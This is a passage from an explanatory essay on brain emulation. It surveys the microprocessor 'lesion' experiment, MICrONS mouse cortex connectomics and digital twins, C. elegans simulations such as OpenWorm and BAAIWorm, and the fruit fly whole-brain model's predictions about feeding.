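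Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in each region of the chip and found rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but on the chip these are by-products of the computation. They then used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

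The most encouraging result came from a method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, and neuroscientists usually take such a match as a sign that the brain uses the variable. But someone who did not already know how a processor works would learn very little from finding that it has a clock.

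### How far the result carries over to brains

A neuroscientist could reply that brains differ from chips. A chip uses the same adder for every program, so looking for a part that belongs to one game is bound to fail, whereas the regions of a large brain are specialised to some degree. Jonas and Kording accept that a mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. They add that brains evolved, are analogue, work on many things in parallel, and have cells with vastly more inputs than a transistor. They tell readers to be sceptical about generalising from one to the other.

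Most of these differences, however, make the chip easier to understand than a brain. It has one kind of component, a few thousand parts and no randomness, and its simulator allows any experiment. The reply is strongest for lesions, because damage to a specialised region can reveal something about what the region does. It is weaker for tuning, since a neuron can seem tuned to a feature merely because it lies upstream or downstream of the cells that compute it.

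Another reply is that Jonas and Kording used the methods without hypotheses. Neuroscientists normally design a task to isolate one function, but a game that is starting up uses many at once. Jonas and Kording agree that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They also agree that a theory would have helped, because they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

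This is a good defence of neuroscience, but it does not help anyone who hopes that data will produce the theory, because the idea of an adder has to come from somewhere else. Yamakawa's procedure for assigning functions to circuits is one way to supply such ideas. Jonas and Kording are unsure that guessing and testing will be enough. They cite Spaun as a model that has begun to behave in some human-like ways, but they would be impressed if any existing large-scale model matched the brain reasonably well, because there are so many possible models and so little evidence. They write that people may eventually guess the right model if the brain is simple, but that the search may never converge if it isn't.

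The experiment is more encouraging for the simulation route. The simulated chip ran its games even though none of the analyses could explain how, and Jonas and Kording note that they could not have done their study without the wiring map. But the simulation also depended on knowing exactly how a transistor behaves, and neuroscientists have no comparable rule for each neuron and synapse.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

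In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote that neuroscientists could not hope to have, for example, "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) consortium published a first draft of this in April 2025. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the consortium made it from one male mouse.

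Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas held the mouse's head still above a treadmill and showed it film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns. Over 14 sessions, they used calcium imaging to record activity from an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire, in the primary visual cortex and three higher visual areas. A team at the Allen Institute in Seattle then worked in shifts around the clock for 12 days to cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. They imaged most of the slices over six months with five electron microscopes. Researchers at Princeton used software to reconstruct the cells from these images.

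The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million detected synapses. The Allen Institute puts the number of reconstructed neurons at 120,000, whereas Bae and colleagues count 84,035 that software and proofreaders have separated from their neighbours. In a sample checked by hand, the software had found 89 per cent of the synapses, and 96 per cent of its detections were correct.

The wiring and the recordings had to come from the same animal. A type of neuron in a fly often has only a few cells, and they do much the same thing in every fly, so researchers can combine one fly's wiring with another's recordings. In a mammal, a single type has a huge number of cells that respond best to different stimuli. Experts matched 15,439 neurons in the electron microscope images to the same neurons in the recordings, and automated methods matched more.

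The consortium has not yet fully met Crick's request. The software traces dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, very accurately, but it often loses the thinner axons. By September 2024, people and correction software had made more than a million edits, yet only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, some still incomplete. An axon can require 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week. The recordings also miss single spikes, leave out inhibitory neurons and come from different sessions. Bae and colleagues see no fundamental technical barrier to making more datasets of this size, although an entire mouse or human brain would cost far more.

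### Predicting responses to new images

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on recordings of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to estimate how those neurons would have responded to videos the mouse hadn't watched. They call the network a *digital twin* of the mouse's visual cortex.

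The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position. Another turns running speed and pupil size into an estimate of how alert the animal was. The core combines these inputs and extracts visual features, such as edges and movement, while retaining information about earlier frames. A readout then predicts the activity of each neuron *i*, roughly as

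rᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ · h(pᵢ, t)

Here *h(pᵢ, t)* is the list of the core's features at time *t* at the neuron's position *pᵢ* in the visual field, and *wᵢ* is a list of 512 weights for how much each feature matters to that neuron. All the neurons share the core, and only *pᵢ* and *wᵢ* are specific to each neuron.

Sharing the core between mice helps because a session with one mouse provides only about an hour of recordings. Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings, covering about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, and then froze it. For a new mouse, they had to fit only the other three parts.

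They scored the network by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same clip, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the result by an estimate of the best correlation that any model could achieve:

normalised score = correlation with the recording / highest achievable correlation

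On new videos, models built on the shared core reached a median score of 0.65 in all the new test mice with less than 30 minutes of training data from each, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. On the MICrONS mouse, the shared core raised the range of session medians from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

Wang and colleagues trained the network only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to still images, moving dots, flashing dots, noise and drifting stripes. For the drifting stripes, it scored above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse. Among the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, the median difference between the preferred angle in the model and the angle measured in the animal was 4 degrees.

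These results are strong for a model of visual cortex, but with a score of 0.7, the model captures only about half of the predictable variation (0.7² = 0.49). The tests showed new images to mice that could run on a treadmill but had no task, so a model could pass them without being able to predict what the same neurons do when a mouse explores a field or learns something.

### Wiring rules in the mouse

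Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the digital twin to study which neurons connect to which. For each of 148 neurons with manually proofread axons, they compared the cells it connected to with two control groups. Cells in the first group had dendrites within 5 micrometres of the axon but no synapse with it. Cells in the second were elsewhere in the same region. They needed the first group to tell whether an axon connects preferentially to certain cells or merely grows where those cells are common.

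The researchers then measured how similarly each pair of neurons responded to videos. In every session, the mouse had watched the same six clips ten times, which gave a rough measure of similarity. The twin could predict responses to 250 new clips. In control experiments on other mice, its similarity estimates were closer to a benchmark measurement than those from recordings of only six clips.

Neurons connected by synapses responded more similarly than the near misses, which in turn responded more similarly than the distant controls. This *like-to-like* rule held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher areas, and for connections in both directions between them. Most earlier evidence had come from small volumes, usually within a single layer of the primary visual cortex.

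The twin also let Ding and colleagues separate the features a neuron responds to (*wᵢ*) from where in the visual field it responds (*pᵢ*). An axon tended to run alongside the dendrites of cells that resembled its own cell in both respects. Whether it formed synapses with those cells depended on how similar their features were, not on how close their locations were. They suggest that plasticity at individual synapses depends on shared features, while other processes, perhaps during development, guide axons to the right area.

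In three of the four types of projection, cells that receive input from the same neuron resembled each other even more than the like-to-like rule predicts.

The rules describe tendencies, some of them slight. For example, the correlation between the size of a synapse and the similarity of the two neurons it connects is only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. Nobody could reconstruct the circuit from rules like these. Ding and colleagues also found the pairwise rule when they used the recordings directly, so the rule is not an artefact of the model.

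The psychologist Donald Hebb had long ago proposed that neurons that fire together wire together, and theorists had built like-to-like connections into models of memory. The new data let Ding and colleagues test and refine this hypothesis across layers and areas. Unlike Jonas and Kording when they analysed the chip, they had an idea of what to look for and a control group that could prove it wrong.

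### Prediction, mechanism and explanation

Researchers can reproduce a circuit's mechanism and still be unable to explain what it does. They can also predict the circuit's activity without reproducing its mechanism, as the digital twin does. Wang and colleagues trained the twin without any wiring data, and the units of its core do not stand for particular cells. The modelled neurons do not influence each other, because each gets its predicted activity straight from the core. Deleting one from the trained twin would therefore leave every other prediction unchanged, whereas silencing the same neuron in the mouse would change the firing of the cells it drives.

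In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the twin simulates part of the visual cortex but does not emulate it. Its weights carry some information about anatomy. A simple classifier could use them to assign neurons to 11 anatomical types with 32 per cent accuracy, against 9 per cent by chance. That is useful for studying how structure relates to function, but it doesn't make the network work like the tissue. Ding and colleagues say they treat the twin as a black box.

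The simulated 6502 reproduces the chip's mechanism. If someone disables a transistor, a game fails because a signal no longer reaches the next part of the circuit. To reproduce the mechanism of mouse visual cortex, researchers would have to build a network of model cells from the MICrONS wiring, then check that it responds as the tissue does when they switch off chosen neurons. The wiring data are a start, but many axons are incomplete or leave the imaged volume.

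Another difficulty, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is that connectomes of large brains are becoming feasible much sooner than recordings of all their cells. Anyone simulating such a brain will have to infer the behavior of many neurons from their structure and molecules, and no one yet knows how to do this reliably. MICrONS gives researchers examples to learn from because it includes both the wiring and the activity of the same neurons. It may therefore contribute more to simulation as training data than as part of a finished model.

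Explaining a circuit means saying what it computes and how its arrangement achieves this, as one can for an adder. The MICrONS team has made a modest start on such an explanation. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 recurrently connected units to classify images, and it developed a similar like-to-like pattern that nobody had built in. Removing like-to-like connections reduced accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. These connections push the network into similar states when it receives similar images, which may be why they help with classification. The cortex may use its like-to-like connections for the same purpose, but nobody removed any connections from the mouse, so the only evidence is the analogy with the artificial network.

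Prediction mainly helps researchers test their work on either route, since a theory must explain how the brain works and a detailed simulation must reproduce its mechanisms. Theorists can run many more trials on the digital twin than on a mouse, and simulation builders can check their models against the same recordings. In principle, a network that predicted the signals from a human brain to its muscles in every situation would be an AGI, but it would have to generalise from recorded situations to the whole of human life, a much larger step than the digital twin's step from films to drifting stripes.

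### Looking for principles inside the models

Several groups now use digital twins to look for general principles. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes using them to screen more than a million images per neuron, far more than any animal could watch, and to generate new images that would drive or suppress each cell. It proposes that one neuron can signal two features, one by firing above its baseline and the other by firing below it. The paper acknowledges that this conclusion rests mainly on predicted responses, although the researchers compared different models and used only neurons whose responses the models predicted well.

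*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* concerns neurons whose receptive field, the patch of the visual scene to which a cell responds, has a fixed part and a variable part. In one analysis, the researchers inserted 10,000 fragments of natural images into one part while keeping the neuron's preferred pattern in the other, and used the model to predict how the response changed with the fineness of the detail. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* applies a digital twin to the signals that the eye sends to a structure beneath the cortex. The positions that this model learned for its inputs matched their anatomical layout. This match is better evidence that the model is accurate than that it has revealed a new principle.

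Findings about what single neurons prefer carry the risk that Jonas and Kording identified. A perfect digital twin of the 6502 would contain the same transistors that seemed to respond to brightness, and testing a million more images on it would not show that they had no direct part in setting brightness. The study of fixed and variable receptive fields has an advantage because its researchers also looked for neurons with such fields in the MICrONS mouse, where they could examine the wiring. Wiring can rule out some explanations of a response, but experimenters would still have to switch off the supposed inputs in a living animal to find out whether the response depends on them.

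## The worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. Experimenters come closer to being able to stimulate any neuron and record all the others in this worm than in any other animal. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and researchers can find the same ones in every worm. With these, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe, it crawls towards salt, seeks its preferred temperature, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it has met alongside something harmful. Biologists have had a map of most of the worm's wiring since 1986, but nobody has built a model that reproduces this range of behaviour. Unlike with the 6502's transistors, nobody has fully measured how the worm's neurons respond to their inputs.

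### What the wiring diagram leaves out

John White and his colleagues spent 15 years on the 1986 diagram. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the work, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current pass directly from one cell to another. The diagram combined parts of five animals and left a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) added new reconstructions of that region and cautioned that knowing the wiring alone may not be enough to understand how a nervous system works. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. Even between hermaphrodites of the same age, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the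 synaptic connections can differ.

A very simple model of a neuron shows how much a wiring diagram leaves open. Let Vᵢ be the voltage of neuron *i*, measured from its resting level:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ s(Vⱼ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

The first sum is the input from other neurons *j* through chemical synapses, the second is the input through gap junctions, and Iᵢ is input from the senses. The diagram shows which of the weights wᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼ are zero. It indicates the strength of the others only roughly and does not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. It also lacks τᵢ, which sets how quickly the neuron reacts, and the function *s*, which gives how much transmitter a neuron releases at each voltage.

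Recordings of an undisturbed worm do not determine these numbers either, because many of the worm's neurons come in left and right pairs that tend to be active together. If a third neuron receives input from both members of a pair, weights of 2 and 2 predict the same response as weights of 3 and 1, or 5 and −1, as long as both members have the same activity. Experimenters have to stimulate one member of the pair alone to tell these weights apart.

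Researchers often infer whether one neuron excites or inhibits another from the genes that the two cells use to make transmitters and receptors. Randi, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) that this inference can be wrong. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that carries signals between cells.

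The electrical properties of each cell are also hard to measure. The most direct method, patch-clamp recording, attaches a fine glass pipette to the cell. The experimenter has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still, and record from one or a few cells at a time. Few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire spikes, and its motor neurons seem to transmit smoothly varying voltages. The usual point-neuron model, which fires at a threshold, is therefore a poor place to start.

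Neuropeptides are a bigger problem, because many act as neuromodulators and the equation has no term for signals that bypass the synapses. They give the worm a second, chemical network alongside its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and that biologists have identified 461 pairings between neuropeptides and receptors. Taylor, Santpere and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system*, measured gene activity in all 118 classes of the worm's neurons and found that each class has its own combination of neuropeptide genes and receptors.

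### OpenWorm

Modellers ran into these gaps early. A 2005 project, Virtual C. elegans, simulated the control of movement, but its builders had to use machine learning to estimate values that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, started in 2011 as an international collaboration that anyone could join. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built the software in modules so that researchers could replace parts as better data arrived.

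*OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview of the project by Sarma and colleagues, describes the hope for a platform that biologists would use as routinely as other methods, in which they could easily remove any connection and see what changed. According to the overview, the project put so much work into the body because a nervous system without one could not show realistic behaviour. A worm's movements depend on the fluid or gel it pushes against.

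One OpenWorm program, c302, models the nervous system from the connectome at whatever level of detail the user chooses, from simple firing units to compartment models with ion channels. Another, Sibernetic, simulates the muscles, the skin and the surrounding fluid. The team had electrical measurements for only a small subset of the ion channels and estimated the others from related channels in other species. The resulting virtual worm could make basic crawling movements. In the version Sarma and colleagues described, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not sense its own posture or surroundings. The simulation has not reproduced a real worm's search for food or a comfortable temperature, or any learning.

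A simulated worm's crawling is weak evidence that its neurons are modelled correctly. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) note that many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the neurons' properties from the movement. They admire OpenWorm's work on the physics of swimming and the properties of muscle, and attribute its lack of a faithful nervous system to missing experiments, writing that "Data was the limiting factor all along."

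### Stimulating the neurons one by one

Randi and colleagues at Princeton supplied some of the missing data. They bred a strain of worm for combined optogenetics and calcium imaging, with neurons coloured to help identify each one. They focused a laser on one neuron for a fraction of a second, filmed the neurons in the head, and moved to another neuron 30 seconds later. They did this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms, which were awake but could hardly move.

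Pooled across worms, the recordings cover 186 of the 188 neurons in the head. They include 23,433 pairs in which one neuron was stimulated and the other recorded, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs there. In 1,310 of these pairs, about 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Randi and colleagues call these pairs functionally connected, although the signal may have passed through other cells. Many other pairs gave results too uncertain to classify.

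Because signals take indirect paths, the researchers could not simply compare the responses with the synapse counts. They needed a model that would follow a signal along every path in the wiring diagram. Theirs took the strength of each connection from synapse counts, its sign from gene expression, and its timing from common assumptions. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, however, the predictions were very poor. Randi and colleagues scored them with

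R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared variation around the average response)

The wiring model scored below 0, the score a model would get by predicting the average response for every pair. A perfect model would score 1.

They then tested possible explanations. First they used a computer to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measured responses, allowing only connections in the diagram. The fit improved but was still poor, so wrong strengths and signs were probably not the only problem. Next they repeated the stimulation in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and some related chemicals. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better, as expected if some signalling in normal worms bypasses the synapses.

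The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron, called URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly when the researchers stimulated RID, but the responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only by such routes. Some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second, although neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow.

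The comparison understates how informative the wiring is if the model's assumptions about timing are wrong. The strain is also unhealthy, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second instead of the usual 0.15, and the same stimulus could produce responses of different sizes or opposite signs. But two of the findings do not depend on any model. Many neurons joined by a synapse had no detectable effect on each other, while RID strongly affected neurons that it reaches only through weak, indirect paths. The measured responses also predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring did. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* now lists the atlas as primary data for one stage of checking the project's models.

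### BAAIWorm and other recent models

In December 2024 a team led by Lei Ma in Beijing published BAAIWorm, a simulation in which signals run from the worm's brain to its body and back. The concentration of food around the worm determines the input to its sensory neurons. Their activity spreads through the network to the motor neurons, which contract the muscles. The worm moves by pushing against the fluid around it, and this changes the concentration it senses. It zigzags towards food, as real worms do.

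The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes the network as covering all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026), a robotics study that uses the same network, also gives 136, joined by 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions. The values in the model come from several kinds of source:

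| Part of BAAIWorm | Source of the values |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Measured, in the connectome |
| Shapes of the neurons | Measured, with cell models taken over from OpenWorm |
| Electrical behaviour of five neurons | Checked against patch-clamp recordings |
| Electrical behaviour of the other neurons | Inferred from neurons in the same functional group |
| Strengths and delays of the connections | Fitted, to make the network's activity realistic |
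| Body and muscles | Based on anatomy, with simplified fluid forces |
| Neuropeptides | Left out |

The team measured or borrowed most of the structure and fitted the values that the wiring diagram lacks. They did not strictly require each synapse to match what is known about its transmitter. They compared the correlations between the simulated neurons with those in calcium recordings and found a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since they had tuned the connections to produce realistic activity, this figure mainly shows that the tuning worked. Very different connection strengths might have fitted about as well.

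The team also found that removing the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model changed the network's activity and made the simulated worm move forward less well. This shows what the model needs to crawl. To find out whether the real worm works the same way, one would have to stimulate the model's neurons one at a time and compare the responses with the atlas.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* makes this comparison for a much smaller circuit, the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. With no stimulus, the simulated circuit settles into a state in which the neurons for forward movement are more active than those for reversing. An earlier paper, *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), explains that the researchers got the weights by running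 linear regressions on 22 calcium recordings, each with 64 to 106 identified neurons, and averaging the results. If a recording lacked one neuron of a highly correlated left-right pair, they used the other's activity for both. This is sensible, but the regression can't separate the effects of the two neurons in those recordings.

A model built with software called modWorm has a wider range of movement. According to *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, the model joins the complete connectome to seven modules, such as those for muscle dynamics and feedback from the body. With suitably timed stimuli, it crawls forwards and backwards, turns, and avoids obstacles or threats. The thesis also uses the model to make predictions that experimenters could test about which neurons may take part in responses such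 as the reaction to touch.

The 2026 robotics study instead uses BAAIWorm's network as the middle part of a robot's controller. One trained network converts camera images into currents for the 15 sensory neurons, and another converts the voltages of the 80 motor neurons into movements. The worm's connections stay fixed while the two trained networks learn from demonstrations. Even if such a robot did very well, that would be weak evidence that the simulated worm is accurate, because the trained networks could learn to work with many different circuits.

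### A plan to measure every neuron's response

Haspel and colleagues want to collect the data for a faithful model directly. Konrad Kording, co-author of the microprocessor experiment, is among them. For each neuron *j* they want to find its input-output function:

yⱼ(t) = fⱼ(recent activity of all cells that influence *j*, internal state)

The function includes every influence on the neuron, whether through a synapse or not, but it does not represent the ion channels that produce the response. The plan therefore needs less biological detail than BAAIWorm but far more experiments.

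The worms would carry a light-activated protein in a few randomly chosen neurons. If each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making the protein, most worms will have it in one to three neurons, and those without it can serve as controls. Fine channels of fluid would bring ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope. The researchers would flash a light over all of them and film every neuron about ten times a second. The equipment would be simpler and cheaper than Princeton's because it would not need to aim a laser at single cells. In some worms, the light would stimulate two or three neurons together.

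After the recordings, the researchers would preserve some of the worms, make the tissue swell so that light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and map the wiring and important molecules. They would then train an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity from the others, connect it to a simulated body, and see if the simulated worm behaves like a real one.

They estimate that one set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. Their statistical calculation, which they call very uncertain, gives a much smaller requirement of 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That is 250 hours, though the paper gives it as 250 days. In a trial on an artificial network of 100 simple neurons, stimulating cells during the recording improved the predictions much more than recording for longer did.

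I suspect 250 hours is too low. Randi and colleagues recorded for up to 75 hours and still could not classify many of the neuron pairs in the head. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an estimate from Simeon and colleagues (2024), who trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for about 20 steps, or 14 seconds. If their errors keep falling at the same rate with more data, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. Most of the 284 worms had not been stimulated, so the perturbation plan might need fewer.

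Haspel and colleagues would count the project a success if a group of perhaps 1,000 virtual worms, with slightly different parameters, reacted to any stimulation as a group of real worms does. The model should also crawl, feed, defecate, lay eggs and mate. They leave out learning because recordings of a few minutes can't capture it. This is a serious omission for a step towards AGI. Paralysing the worms is also a risk, because a neuron may respond differently when the animal is moving.

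They accept that the method will not scale directly to people, because a human cortical neuron has on the order of 10,000 inputs. Instead, they hope researchers can learn from the worm how to predict a neuron's input-output function from a connectome labelled with molecules, then apply that method to larger brains. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that the plan had no public budget or funding proposal. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that the tools for mapping and controlling the worm's whole nervous system now exist, but that the available datasets are still too small and come from different worms.

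### A hard problem or the wrong data

In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) repeats a common complaint from sceptics that if the 1986 wiring diagram has not led to a convincing digital worm, there is little reason to expect anyone to emulate a larger brain. Schons, who worked on the 2025 report with Zanichelli, agrees that the behaviour of OpenWorm and BAAIWorm is "limited and often inaccurate", but he thinks both are remarkable achievements for the comparatively little money spent on them.

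The history supports him to some extent. For most of the time since 1986, nobody could have collected the data that a faithful model needs, and few people were trying. Optogenetics first worked in the worm in 2005, and the colour code that identifies nearly every neuron dates from 2021. According to the 2025 report, researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. In the main example, they filmed about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, for about 1,000 minutes in total. Computing power was not the obstacle, since an ordinary computer can run a model of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation in any species.

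The sceptics also have a point, because the atlas shows that more of the same data would not have been enough. Even with the best available connection strengths and signs, the known wiring predicted the responses poorly. Advocates were aware of the chemistry by 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an emulation would probably have to include neuromodulation. But Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes neuropeptides, and nobody yet knows how to calculate their effects from a map of a dead animal's nervous system.

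Some of this difficulty may be specific to the worm. Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusing neuropeptides may suit a very small animal, and that in a larger brain they might act more slowly or over a shorter range. Other difficulties grow with brain size, above all the number of cells to stimulate.

I think the lack of suitable data explains OpenWorm's results better than any flaw in the idea of simulating cells. It excuses the field as a whole less, because much of the work turned out to be finding out which data are needed. The perturbation plan would help decide between these explanations if researchers kept some combinations of stimulated neurons out of the training data and tested whether the model could predict their effects. If it failed after training on thousands of worms, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

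## The fruit fly

An adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. Yet the strongest evidence so far for the simulation route comes from a fly model that is much cruder than OpenWorm or BAAIWorm. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates almost the whole brain from its wiring diagram. The model gives every neuron the same electrical properties, has one fitted parameter and was not trained on any task. It predicted which neurons would make a living fly extend its proboscis, the tubular mouthpart it eats with, and most of these predictions were right.

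### Mapping the brain

The fly's brain takes up about 0.04 cubic millimetres, a twenty-fifth of the volume of mouse cortex that the MICrONS consortium mapped. That is enough for a fly to walk, fly, groom, fight and learn from experience, and for males to court females with songs made by vibrating their wings.

Researchers finished imaging a female fruit fly's entire brain under an electron microscope in 2018. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing a first sample of 120 neurons took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would have taken about 700 years of full-time work. The FlyWire project used software to trace the cells in the same images. Proofreading the first version took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). The resulting map has about 50 million synapses.

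Flies also have better genetic tools for targeting specific types of neuron than worms or mice do. Geneticists have bred thousands of fly strains in which only one or a few types of neuron carry a chosen gene, so an experimenter can use optogenetics to switch a single cell type on or off in a behaving animal. If a model predicts that a little-studied type of neuron triggers feeding, researchers can usually test the prediction.

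Recording the fly's neurons is harder, because they are very small and the fine air tubes that supply the brain with oxygen scatter and distort light. Schons estimates that researchers can record about 1 per cent of the fly's neurons with single-cell resolution, against roughly half in the worm. Fly modellers have therefore had to rely on wiring, with few recordings, whereas the digital twin of mouse visual cortex was built from plentiful recordings and no wiring data.

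### One rule for every neuron

Shiu and colleagues used a leaky integrate-and-fire model, a common kind of point neuron. Each neuron *i* has a voltage vᵢ and a second quantity gᵢ, which holds the recent input from other neurons:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

With no input, gᵢ is zero and the voltage drifts back to its resting value, V_rest, which is −52 millivolts. The constant T, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly this happens. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and ignores its input for 2.2 milliseconds. When another neuron *j* fires, gᵢ jumps by an amount wⱼᵢ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The size of the jump is

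wⱼᵢ = W × sⱼ × nⱼᵢ

Here nⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* in the connectome, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. W is the strength of one synapse and is the same everywhere in the brain. With these constants, a single spike from one neuron can make a resting neuron fire only if at least about 160 synapses connect the first to the second. Otherwise, several spikes have to arrive close together.

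All the constants except W came from earlier measurements and models of flies. Shiu and colleagues set W at 0.275 millivolts so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, would fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The model's only fitted number therefore came from the feeding circuit, which was also the first circuit they tested.

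A connectome does not include the signs of the connections, so these needed more guesswork. Other researchers had trained software to predict the transmitter at each synapse from its appearance. Shiu and colleagues counted a neuron as inhibitory if the software assigned GABA or glutamate to more than half of its output sites, and as excitatory otherwise. This put neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7 per cent of the total, in the excitatory group, although these chemicals are neuromodulators and a positive sign describes their effects poorly.

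The riskiest assumption was that glutamate is inhibitory. It can excite or inhibit in flies, and about 24 per cent of the neurons appear to use it. When the researchers made it excitatory instead, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding, as they do in real flies. The results depended less on W. With the sensory input adjusted to compensate when necessary, lowering W by 30 per cent cut the model's overall accuracy from 91 to 85 per cent, and raising it by 30 per cent cut accuracy to 88 per cent.

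To run an experiment, the researchers choose some neurons, make them fire at random times at a set average rate, and count the spikes in the rest of the brain. The other neurons start out silent because model neurons fire only when they receive input. Simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so computing power was not an obstacle.

### Predictions about feeding

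Feeding was a convenient test because the mapped brain contains the whole pathway, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons that move the proboscis. Most other behaviour also depends on the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the FlyWire map leaves out.

When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired, along with several other motor neurons for the proboscis. When they stimulated the neurons on one side only, the MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which curve the proboscis towards the food. With the real connection weights, MN9 responded in every run, but after the researchers shuffled the weights among the connections, it responded in only one run out of 100.

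Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding when switched on. In the model, all ten correctly responded to sugar, and eight activated MN9. The model was less accurate about the five types that are necessary for feeding. Silencing them in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than the chosen threshold of 20 per cent in only three cases.

The team already knew these results. For a fairer test, they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time in ten flies each, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would cause a response, and ten did. Of the 95 types it predicted would cause no response, four did.

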